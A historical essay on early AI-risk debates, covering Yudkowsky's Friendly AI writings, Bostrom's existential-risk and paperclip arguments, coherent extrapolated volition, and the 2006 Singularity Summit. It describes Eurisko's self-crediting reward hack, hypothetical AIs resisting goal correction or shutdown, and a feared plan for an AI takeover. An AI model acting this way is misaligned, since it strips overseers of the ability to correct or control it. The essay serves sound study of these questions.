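The best-known proposal for controlling robots came from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Under his three laws, robots must not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and must protect themselves unless this breaks either of the other two. Yudkowsky called the laws a literary device. They assume the machine has desires of its own that must be held back, and he thought this could not last in a program able to rewrite itself. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. The programmers would have to add an inhibition against changing the laws, add another to protect that inhibition, and interrupt the AI whenever its thinking became sophisticated enough to find a way around them.

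Yudkowsky also had little patience with attempts to word the perfect command. A person who decides to cross the street doesn't pave it over, or spend the rest of their life crossing it, because they know why they wanted to get to the other side. He wanted to give the AI the understanding behind a wish instead of the wish itself. He compared such an AI to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but never did, because he cared about people and it would have hurt them. An AI that cared about people would, for the same reason, leave its goals unchanged even if it had full access to them. This explains why a machine might keep good values once it has them, but not how to give it those values, which is probably the harder problem.

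### How the goals could fail

People most often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if a subgoal overthrew the supergoal. He called this "subgoal stomp" and compared it to putting on your shoes before your socks. In his main example, somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the proof, which kills everyone, including the person who asked for it.

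Yudkowsky thought this could happen in two ways. First, the AI might not look far enough ahead to notice the consequences. This did not worry him much, because a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system should be clever enough to see that people would object, and a machine prone to such errors would make smaller ones in the laboratory first. Second, the programmers might make the proof the AI's supergoal, leaving out their reasons for wanting it. He said this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but complained that people worried about controlling AI were constantly proposing to turn one subgoal or another into a supergoal in the same way, because a rule sounds safer when it is absolute.

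Wireheading takes its name from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. An AI would do something similar if it raised its internal measure of success without doing the work. A program called Eurisko had already done this in the early 1980s. Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb and scored each on the value of its discoveries. One rule's score rose almost to the maximum of 999. Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program, eventually found that this rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. He solved the problem by moving a small part of the program to where the rest could not alter it.

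Yudkowsky expected Lenat's solution to work only while an AI was young. In the long run he relied on the AI's own judgement. It would compare possible futures by its present goals, and would see a future in which it had an enormous score but had helped nobody as a malfunction. This is a good answer for a machine whose goal is already about the world, but it does not show that a machine trained to raise a score will end up caring about the world instead of the score. The same doubt applied to Bill Hibbard's proposal for AIs that would learn to value human happiness.

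### A machine that could doubt its goals

The most original part of the book dealt with a machine whose programmers have given it the wrong supergoal. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and the programmers decide that the third was a mistake. The AI predicts that if it lets them delete the third goal, its future self will work for only two of the three things it now wants, so it stops them to ensure that its future self will work for all three.

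Yudkowsky called his solution "external reference semantics". The AI would treat its current goals as a guess about what friendliness is, much as a scientist treats a theory as a guess about nature. The programmers would know more about friendliness than a young AI, so what they told it would be evidence, and an AI trying to make its guess accurate would have a reason to let them correct it.

He worked through the arithmetic with a simpler statement, that curiosity leads to discoveries. The AI initially gives this a 10% chance of being true. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the statement is true in 10,000, and in 9,000 of those the programmers say so. It is false in the other 90,000, and the programmers wrongly say it is true in only 9 of them. When the AI hears them say it, it must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the statement is true in 9,000 of these, or 99.9%. This result depends almost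 entirely on the 9, which reflects the AI's belief that the programmers would hardly ever say such a thing if it were false.

The book shows why this matters in a series of imaginary conversations. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it says it will turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It refuses to be corrected because that would mean fewer copies. His next AI aims to satisfy him, and it offers to rewire his brain so that anything will satisfy him. A third accepts his correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. The last AI reasons that it has been wrong about its goals before, and that a ten-second delay is a very small loss compared with losing the Midwest, so it asks him first.

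Yudkowsky admitted that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough. If the programmers' typed words raise and lower the probabilities, the AI may treat the words as its real goal, which brings back the problem of wireheading. There must also be something for the AI's guesses about its goals to be right or wrong about. In 2001 he hoped that any competent team would end up with the same AI, because each AI would correct its makers' errors and arrive at the same morality. That hope looks much like his old belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right.

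### How people received the book

The institute printed two endorsements at the front of the book. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". K. Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation*, wrote that it had begun to fill in one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. Publishers choose favourable endorsements, so these are weak evidence of what readers in general thought, but they show that two of the best-known people in the institute's small community took the problem seriously.

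The book also advised governments not to intervene. Yudkowsky expected any law to require unbreakable rules like Asimov's, because those sound safe to a committee. He rejected Bill Joy's call to give up the most dangerous technologies, arguing that computers would keep getting faster and the first AI would then come from whichever country or group had ignored the ban. He proposed instead choosing which technology should arrive first and speeding up its development.

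Yudkowsky soon disowned the book. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. In it he had remarked in passing that he usually distrusted mathematics, but by the middle of the decade he was working with several mathematicians on proofs about programs that reason about themselves. The hope that the AI would correct its makers' philosophy lasted longer, though in a different form.

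### Bostrom's existential risks

Bostrom, then in the philosophy department at Yale, sent the Extropians a draft of his own paper on 12 May (Bostrom, 2001), a few weeks after Yudkowsky's announcement. He had just presented it at a Foresight Institute gathering. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), appeared in a peer-reviewed online journal that the World Transhumanist Association had founded. The paper was meant to define a class of disasters and work out what belonged in it, and it says much less than *Creating Friendly AI* about how a superintelligence might work.

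Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). He left a third dimension, probability, out of the grid.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

"Terminal" covers more than death. A life sentence is terminal in this sense because it permanently destroys a person's chance of living the life they want. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk likewise covers permanent damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction. A war that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually recovered, but a stable world dictatorship might, even if it killed nobody.

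Bostrom judged whether something was an existential risk by what people knew at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but he still called the test the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure beforehand. He thought people were badly prepared for such risks because they had learned to handle plagues, wars and car accidents by trial and error, which doesn't work when a single error could cause extinction.

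He divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into posthumans, perhaps because civilisation collapses after using up the easily reached coal and oil. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable, for instance because one uploaded person has taken over and arranged everything to suit himself. A "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that slowly evolves away from everything people value.

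Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, and he put badly programmed superintelligence fourth. It came after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody shuts down, and just ahead of engineered viruses. He gave superintelligence one short paragraph, with an example much like Yudkowsky's, in which a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator. He listed it again among the shrieks, in case the machine imposed its faulty goals without killing everyone.

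Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no calculation, so the number mostly shows how worried he was. He added that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were only 1%.

Controversially, the definition counts a future in which people live well for ever but never become posthuman as a disaster. Probably only someone who already wants a posthuman future would agree. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the first wave of research on existential risk to an explicitly transhumanist and "techno-utopian" view of the world. Its title comes from Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters of the past, including both world wars, were "mere ripples" from the point of view of humankind as a whole. But most of the risks on the list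 do not depend on transhumanism. People with no wish to become posthuman still had good reason to worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses, and the list placed superintelligence between those two.

### The paperclip example

A year later, Bostrom devoted a paper to superintelligence, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that the designers would choose its original motivations, and that these should be friendly to humans because it might become unstoppably powerful. In the 1998 discussion, he had imagined a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches. This time he used paperclips, and the example became the most famous in the debate.

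Suppose the machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As with the park benches, intelligence doesn't rule this out. The machine may know that people find this goal ridiculous, but that gives it no reason to change the goal, because their approval isn't part of it.

Like Yudkowsky's machine with three supergoals, the paperclip-making machine will also resist any attempt to change its goal, because a change would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to a friendly machine, arguing that a friend who wants to turn himself into someone who would hurt you is not really a friend. A superintelligence can therefore be expected to keep the goal it starts with, whether that goal is friendly or arbitrary.

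Finally, the machine is far better than people at science, engineering and planning, so it achieves its goal. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories and then begins converting the rest of space. Everyone dies, although harming people is not its goal.

Bostrom did not expect anyone to want this. He thought a well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing the goals, or a selfish one might build the machine to serve only themselves. In 1998 he had mentioned such a mistake only briefly, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had thought it would take gibbering stupidity to give a superintelligence a goal like that. The paperclip example made it look like an ordinary engineering error, though one with enormous consequences.

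The argument is strongest in its first step, which shows that a clever machine need not be a good one. Yudkowsky had gotten this wrong for years. The argument gives little indication of how probable the mistake is. It also depends on the machine pursuing one goal without limit and pulling so far ahead that nobody can stop it. A reader who expected many AIs of similar ability, as Sandberg had in 1998, could accept the first step and still doubt the conclusion.

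Bostrom thought somebody would probably build a superintelligence eventually, so people would have to take the risk at some point. He also thought a friendly one could then protect them from other dangers, such as nanotechnology. He therefore recommended building it with great care and as soon as possible.

### What people would want if they knew more

If a superintelligence will defend whatever goal it starts with, somebody has to choose that goal. Giving it present-day values is risky, because people now are unlikely to be right about everything. If the ancient Greeks had given a superintelligence their values, they would have made slavery permanent. In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that.

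Yudkowsky began with an example. You choose box A because you think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. You decided on A, but in an obvious sense you want B. Yudkowsky called what you want in this sense your volition. To extrapolate it, the AI would predict what you would want if you knew more, thought faster, were more like the person you wish you were, and had spent longer growing up alongside other people. It would also have to track how uncertain the prediction was, how much your wishes contradicted one another, and how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. The difficulty of explaining it matters because a wish you couldn't understand is a poor basis for doing anything to you.

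The AI would do this for everybody and act only where the results were coherent. That required strong agreement among many people whose extrapolated wishes were reasonably clear, without strong opposition from others. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about. The procedure was meant only as a starting point. If people's extrapolated wishes were for some other system, or for none, it would replace itself or shut down.

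The proposal drew objections straight away, and Yudkowsky answered many of them in the document itself. One was about whose volition should count. He wanted to include all living people, because programmers who wrote in their own group's values would be stealing the future from everyone else and giving every other group a reason to fight them for control of the AI. Some readers asked about animals. He answered that if people who knew more would want to include animals, the procedure's result would reflect that. This leaves animals dependent on human sympathy, though so would any goal that humans choose.

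Others asked what would happen if people did not converge. A devout believer and an atheist, for example, might move further apart the longer they thought. Yudkowsky did not claim to know how much people would agree. The AI would do nothing on matters where they did not agree, and if they agreed on nothing, the programmers would have to think of something else. He needed people to agree only on a few large matters, such as not wanting everyone to die, which is more plausible than agreement about the good life. But nobody could test this hope about human psychology, and the result might also depend on details of the extrapolation, such as the order in which people learned things.

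The hardest objection was that the programmers would decide whether to run it, and the plan did not require them to ask the rest of humanity first. Yudkowsky suggested a safeguard he called the Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it. The judge was not to request changes, since someone who could keep requesting them until he liked the result would be choosing the future himself. This safeguard would protect people from a disastrous mistake if the judge was wise and the prediction accurate, but it does not answer the objection that a small nonprofit had no right to make the attempt.

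Yudkowsky warned readers that this was not a finished design. He joked that the document would be out of date by late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and he did consider it obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. It described what a Friendly AI should aim at, but not how to make an AI aim at anything. Nobody knew how to write "what people would want if they knew more" as a computer program. He also worried that people would argue about the goal instead of working on the technical problem, because arguing was more fun and anyone could join in.

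## Money, an Oxford institute and a public meeting at Stanford, 2005–2006

When Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in May 2004, the Singularity Institute was looking for donors to match contributions of up to $10,000, so that it could pay him a subsistence salary. Emerson (2004) reported one pledge so far, for $2,000, in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin. Two years later, a co-founder of PayPal was backing the institute, and Yudkowsky was speaking to a full auditorium at Stanford. In those two years, Ray Kurzweil published a bestseller about the singularity and Bostrom became director of an institute at Oxford. The arguments had hardly changed, but far more people now heard them, and a few could work on them for a living.

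### A bestseller and an Oxford institute

Kurzweil, an American inventor, had been publishing books about intelligent machines since 1990. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, reached many more readers than any email list. He used "singularity" to mean a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which means holding a typed conversation that a judge can't tell from a person's. He thought civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s.

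Dick Lepre, who wrote a blog about economics, summarised the reasoning on Daily Kos in May 2006. Within about 20 years, brain scanners would show how the brain works, while computers would keep getting faster and AI software would keep improving. Somebody could then build a machine that thinks as well as a person but perhaps a billion times faster. Others accepted most of this but expected it to take longer, and Kurzweil answered them with the example of the Human Genome Project. As Lepre remembered the figures, the project did 1% of its work in the first half of its fifteen years and the other 99% in the next five. Anything that doubles every year gets from 1% to 100% in under seven years, so people who expect linear progress will badly underestimate it.

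The comparison's weakness is that geneticists knew roughly how long the genome was, but nobody knew how much work it would take to get from the computers of 2005 to a human mind. Hanson had also argued in 1998 that problems can get harder as fast as the tools for solving them improve.

A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought Kurzweil's books had done much to raise interest in this kind of futurism. But the books spread a hopeful version, in which people merge with their machines and have little reason to fear them. The science writer John Horgan recalled, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

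Also in 2005, Oxford University opened the Future of Humanity Institute, which lasted until 2024, with Bostrom as its director. The post gave Emerson a new way to introduce him. In the 2004 bulletin, Emerson listed Bostrom among the conference speakers as chair of the World Transhumanist Association. In a notice that Emerson sent to the popular blog Boing Boing, *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006), Bostrom is the director of an Oxford institute. His views were much the same, but readers who had never heard of transhumanism, or disliked it, now had a reason to listen.

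### Emerson's fundraising and Thiel's $100,000

Tyler Emerson, the Singularity Institute's executive director, specialized in fundraising and nonprofit management, but at first the institute had very little money. His bulletin named every donor for March and April 2004. One man had given $7,000, another donor $1,200 and two others $200 each, and five more gave between $10 and $150 a month. Donations for the two months came to a little over $9,000.

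Emerson's first campaign used the film *I, Robot*, due out that July. Volunteers built a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to explain why Asimov's laws would not make a robot moral, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001. A fundraising drive from July to October brought in $35,000, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011). The institute's tax filings show a year-end balance of about $32,000.

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and by 2005 he was running a hedge fund called Clarium Capital. That December he offered to match donations to the institute, up to $100,000. Donors had given the full amount by 19 February 2006, so the drive raised $200,000. Thiel's half was about three times what the institute had owned at the end of 2004. He had joined its board of advisers on 13 February. In 2006 the institute began paying Yudkowsky a salary instead of research grants.

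The sum mattered much more to the institute than to Thiel. In September 2006 he promised the Methuselah Foundation 35 times as much, $3.5 million, for research on ageing (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research*, 2006), which suggests that AI was still a minor interest of his. But he kept giving to the institute. He helped to fund a $400,000 matching drive in 2007, announced around the time Kurzweil joined the institute's board of directors (Fight Aging!, *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*), and MIRI still lists his foundation among the donors who have given it at least $500,000.

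*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, credited Emerson with winning Thiel over and with turning a personal venture, run on force of will, into a professional organisation. Emerson wrote in with a correction, saying that Thiel had got involved partly because he was impressed by the institute's objectives and especially by Yudkowsky's work.

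### Who organised the Singularity Summit

Emerson's second correction concerned the blogger's claim that the institute was the main force behind the Singularity Summit, a public meeting planned for 13 May at Stanford. He said this was only partly accurate, because the Summit was "a Stanford event" organised by the university's Symbolic Systems Program, and the institute was one of several co-sponsors. The institute later gave a different account. MIRI's page *Singularity Summit* lists MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders and mentions Stanford only as the location of the first meeting.

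The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, supports both versions. It names the Stanford programme as host. The six co-sponsors were the institute, Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a student transhumanist group, a biotechnology company and a design studio. Thiel and Emerson were to moderate, and Emerson was the first contact for journalists. Afterwards Kurzweil's publicist praised Emerson for leading the effort with Kurzweil. So the institute and its friends probably did most of the work, while Stanford provided a hall and its reputation. Emerson had good reason to stress the university's role before the event, when the institute was still little known, and MIRI had less reason to do so once the Summit had become an annual success.

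Admission was free, and the event listing that michaelroyames (2006) posted in April gave the hall about 1,800 seats. Kurzweil's publicist, whose post appears in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, said that more than 1,800 people had filled them and another 1,000 were on the waiting list. These figures are plausible, though a publicist has reason to exaggerate, because a commenter on the listing had also mentioned a waiting list and a free event with famous speakers could easily have filled the hall. Even if the figures were inflated, several times as many people heard about superintelligence that Saturday as had argued about it on the mailing lists.

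### Promise, risk and doubt on one stage

Kurzweil spoke first, on whether the singularity would come gradually or suddenly, and most of what the bloggers recorded was optimistic. He predicted that by 2020, $1,000 would buy a computer with the power of a human brain. He also said that by the late 2020s artificial blood cells would let people sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour, and that within 15 years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. K. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer who had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*, also spoke more about benefits than dangers. He discussed whether tiny machines that build other machines could build on their own progress and make technology accelerate.

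Bostrom spoke about existential risk, going through the definition and the four kinds of disaster from his 2002 paper. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) contains the whole talk. He listed badly programmed superintelligence second among the possible causes of sudden extinction, behind weapons made with nanotechnology and ahead of nuclear war. In 2002 he had listed it fourth. He said the order was partly arbitrary and was based on what might destroy humanity at any time, not on the greatest dangers at that moment. He also said the danger was easiest to see if machine intelligence rose very fast, but that a slower rise could be a threat too.

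Bostrom then reported other people's estimates of the total risk. The astronomer Martin Rees had put it at 50% over the next hundred years and the philosopher John Leslie at 30% over five hundred. The judge Richard Posner gave no number but called it significant, and Bostrom repeated his own 25%. He said these were nearly all the writers who had studied the subject in the past decade, and they agreed that the risk was alarmingly high. But he admitted that the numbers were more or less arbitrary, and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. Both points make the agreement considerably weaker evidence. He had a better argument for focusing on new technologies. Humans have survived earthquakes, asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so those are unlikely to wipe them out in the next hundred, but they have no such record of surviving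 new technologies.

Bostrom used an experiment to explain why so few people worked on existential risk. Researchers had asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of oil. On average people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They were responding to the idea of a dying bird and almost ignoring the number. Bostrom thought something similar happened with human extinction. He told the philanthropists in the hall that even a minute reduction in existential risk was arguably worth more than anything else they could do, at least to someone with a roughly utilitarian outlook, because extinction would also mean losing the whole future of humanity. Someone who gives less weight to people who may never exist need not agree. He said nobody really knew what to do, but he listed research on Friendly AI as one possibility, along with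 watching for epidemics and mapping asteroids.

Yudkowsky spoke near the end of the day, on "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion". He started with what intelligence is. According to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), he then moved on to his familiar case of an AI that rewrites its own code. In the programme, he had set himself the question of how people could shape the explosion to benefit humanity.

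Other speakers also raised dangers. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist, asked whether technology would serve people or control them, and Max More asked whether superintelligence would bring superior wisdom. But only Bostrom and Yudkowsky are known to have treated a badly designed superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction.

The best-known sceptic was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". One listener, writing that July in *Is the singularity near?*, thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. In an interview quoted in *Have you for example asked Douglas Hofstadter why he isn’t doing everything*, Hofstadter said that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mixed solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that he could hardly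 separate them. He compared the result to good food blended with dog excrement.

Hofstadter also had a personal stake in the question. He told another interviewer, in remarks quoted in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, that if AI had come close to human intelligence within 30 years, it would have made him "fear that our minds and souls were not deep". His doubts about the timing therefore partly reflected his hopes. He gave up those doubts in a 2023 interview posted as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, where he recalled that the goal had once seemed "infinitely far away".

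Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the singularity and talked instead about a driverless car. The US Defense Department's research agency had offered $2 million to whoever built the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. In the first race, no entry covered a tenth of the distance. Thrun's team won in 2005, on about 132 miles of dirt road in the Mojave, after receiving the route only two hours before the start. He was the only speaker with a working machine to show, and it offered evidence for both sides of the debate. The car could do nothing but drive, but in a single year the field had gone from failure to a race in which the next three vehicles finished close behind his.

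Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, appeared by video from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image. He objected to wanting the singularity at all. He told the audience that they should aim to live, not to live for ever, that people were less happy than fifty years earlier, and that technology enthusiasts always think more is better. The blogger taking notes thought this was shallow and unfair, since the futurists he knew were just as interested in living now.

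### What the audience made of it

Lepre admired Thrun and Drexler, but the mood stunned him. Many of the speakers feared that Kurzweil's future would end in disaster, and much of the audience seemed to agree, which he attributed to "luddite technophobia". Another blogger complained that "the most reactionary views" got the loudest applause, even in the middle of Silicon Valley. Both men favoured the technology and may have mistaken caution for fear. Still, this sympathetic audience, which had given up a Saturday for the subject, was evidently more inclined to worry than most of the thirteen commentators in Hanson's 1998 discussion.

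Others did not object to the mood but were disappointed by the content. The listener who had liked Hofstadter's talk thought Kurzweil might be the most rigorous speaker apart from Thrun, but could not see much science in the ideas. *Seminal singularity and AGI events* (2006), a post that also covered a workshop on AGI held near Washington a week later, criticized the speakers for developing their ideas alone, sharing no vocabulary, and being biased against doing anything. Newspapers were slower than bloggers to cover the meeting, but the *San Francisco Chronicle* did, and called it a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. Bostrom's new post at Oxford was likely to give a different impression.

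Kip Werking, a reader commenting on the Fight Aging! announcement, had made the sharpest criticism of the institute before the Summit. He said its members seemed far too confident that the singularity would turn out well. Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, was baffled, and replied that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking then asked why they were trying to bring the singularity about sooner, and quoted the institute's website, where its stated mission was still "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity".

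Emerson conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date, so it dated from before Yudkowsky had finished changing his mind. He said the institute meant to find out whether Friendly AI was possible, and to build it only if the research showed that it was. The 2004 bulletin had already included that condition, but it also contained the argument that one should accelerate AI in order to accelerate the singularity. Werking concluded that he still saw a "curious tension" between the institute's pessimism and its enthusiasm. Emerson's reason for going ahead was that somebody would probably build a self-improving machine some day. That is a reason to prepare for one, but it does not show that preparing requires building one first. Neither man discussed whether a government might slow everybody down.

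### Bill Hibbard's protest

Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin programmer from SL4, raised that question three days before the Summit. Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wanted somebody to make the case, but did not try to prove that regulation was necessary. He thought regulation would need a broad public movement behind it, like those for the environment and consumer safety, and that treaties could cover intelligent weapons as they do nuclear ones. He suggested the Dalai Lama as a speaker, but thought the obvious choice was James Hughes, a sociologist active in the World Transhumanist Association, and could not understand why the organisers had left Hughes out.

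Hibbard reviewed the positions of people who had been invited or might have been. He wrote that Kurzweil favoured regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but seemed pessimistic about regulating AI. As evidence he quoted a sentence from *The Singularity Is Near* in which Kurzweil says no "purely technical strategy" would work, because a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. That sentence is about technical safeguards. Hibbard extended it to laws, which is a natural step, since humans write the laws too. Kurzweil took comfort in the idea that AI would be so closely built into human bodies and brains that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". Hibbard replied that the values of some humans had already caused great misery, and that a few people with vastly increased intelligence and their old competitive instincts could create a society most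 others would not want.

Hibbard wrote that Yudkowsky was very clear about the dangers of AI and just as clear about "his contempt for any regulation". He also thought the institute intended to build a friendly AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. The first charge is too strongly worded but right in substance, since Yudkowsky had advised governments in 2001 not to intervene, and had given reasons. The second is close to what the institute had published. Its 2004 bulletin announced a project to produce the world's first AGI, and Yudkowsky had written that he expected a hard takeoff. But Hibbard left out the institute's promise not to start any project that could endanger humanity until it had proved that the result would be good for everyone. Outsiders would have had to take the institute's word for the proof. By 2023, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky was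 campaigning publicly for a halt to advanced AI development.

According to Hibbard, McKibben wanted a complete ban on all the radical new technologies, which Hibbard considered both shameful and politically impossible. In the remarks that bloggers reported from his talk, McKibben appealed to people's sense of what makes a good life and did not call for a ban. If Hibbard was right, though, one speaker on the programme did want governments to act. No speaker argued for a policy between prohibition and leaving the builders alone.

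Hughes had found nothing in which Bostrom called for regulating AI, but had hoped that he might do so in his talk. Bostrom instead called for more research and a community of scholars and policymakers concerned with existential risk. He listed a misguided world government among the possible disasters, but added that he was not taking a side for or against international government. Hughes was on the programme in 2007.

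One correspondent suggested that Hibbard send questions for the speakers, and Hibbard sent two messages. Within weeks he was arguing directly with Yudkowsky about draft chapters that Yudkowsky circulated in June.

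## The June 2006 dispute over whether an AI could learn human values

On 4 June 2006, three weeks after the Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky asked for corrections to two draft chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. He sent his message, *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), to eight addresses, most of them discussion lists, including SL4 and the Extropians. One chapter was about the errors people make when they judge risks, and the other was about AI. He described the AI chapter as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, and wanted links to *Creating Friendly AI* changed to point to it.

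Bill Hibbard found that the AI chapter used his own proposal as the example of a design that would go disastrously wrong. He replied the next day, and he and Yudkowsky argued for ten days about whether a machine could learn human values from examples. In the same thread, Robin Hanson objected to the idea that an AI would improve suddenly, and his objection grew into a separate dispute.

### Why people misjudge large risks

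In the first chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) reasoned that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so anyone who does destroy it will probably do so by mistake. He therefore collected experiments on how people make mistakes. The chapter includes the puzzle about Linda the bank teller and the study of drowning birds that Bostrom had described at Stanford.

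People who live on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when it is very cheap. They seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Yudkowsky thought people might similarly underestimate the risk of extinction, since nobody has lived through one.

Another experiment asked people about a city that had hired no one to watch its drawbridge. Of those told only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those also told that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been legally negligent. Researchers told a third group about the flood and warned them against hindsight bias, but 56% still considered the city negligent. Yudkowsky concluded that people badly underestimate how much it takes to prevent a disaster, because prevention requires acting on every warning that looks equally serious beforehand.

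People also overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Yudkowsky put human extinction in the second group because it could happen in many ways.

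He admitted making one of these errors himself. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, even when they have no information linking the two. When he first thought about the future, he expected more good from AI than from anything else, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems, he still expected about as much good from it, but AI now worried him more than any other technology.

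The experiments help explain why people might neglect a real danger, but they can't show that AI is one. Some also give reasons to doubt the people who fear it. In a separate experiment, people guessed a higher percentage after a wheel of fortune stopped at a high number, and Yudkowsky suspected that films like *The Terminator* influence forecasts in a similar way. A frightening film could make people worry too much as easily as too little. A story in which an AI invents nanotechnology and takes over the galaxy also contains many details, each of which makes it less probable. Yudkowsky warned that people who look for errors only in their opponents' arguments become stupider with every new error they learn to spot.

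### Imagining an AI as a person

The second chapter appeared in the book as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In an August draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too soon that they understand it. He thought one reason might be that they imagine it as a person.

Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky doubted that the artists had asked what a giant insect would find attractive. They found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her that any creature would notice. He also cited an experiment in which people who said they believed God could be everywhere at once retold stories about God as if he were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories with God replaced by a computer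 called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same kind of mistake to a lesser degree.

People can usually predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's position, because evolution gave them much the same brain. An AI would not share that history. Yudkowsky thought two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia, so it made little sense to ask what AIs in general would want.

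Many arguments about AI assumed that it would do something simply because it could, a mistake Yudkowsky called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. His example was the argument that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This leaves out whether the machine would want to bake one. He found the same gap in the hopeful claim that AI will cure diseases and the fearful claim that it will exterminate people.

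He took his alternative from civil engineering. An engineer can design a particular bridge to hold up a 30-ton lorry, even without being able to say whether an arbitrary heap of steel would. The makers of an AI would likewise have to choose a design they understood well enough to predict what it would do.

They could still fail in two ways. Yudkowsky used "philosophical failure" to mean building the wrong thing, so that even a machine that worked perfectly would help nobody. His example was an AI programmed to bring about communism. Many early communists were decent people who expected communism to make workers happier. A machine with communism as its fixed goal would keep imposing it even after learning that it made workers less happy, because the machine's makers had given it their means instead of their end. A technical failure happens when the code does not do what its programmers think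 it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Hibbard's proposal.

### Smiles and tanks

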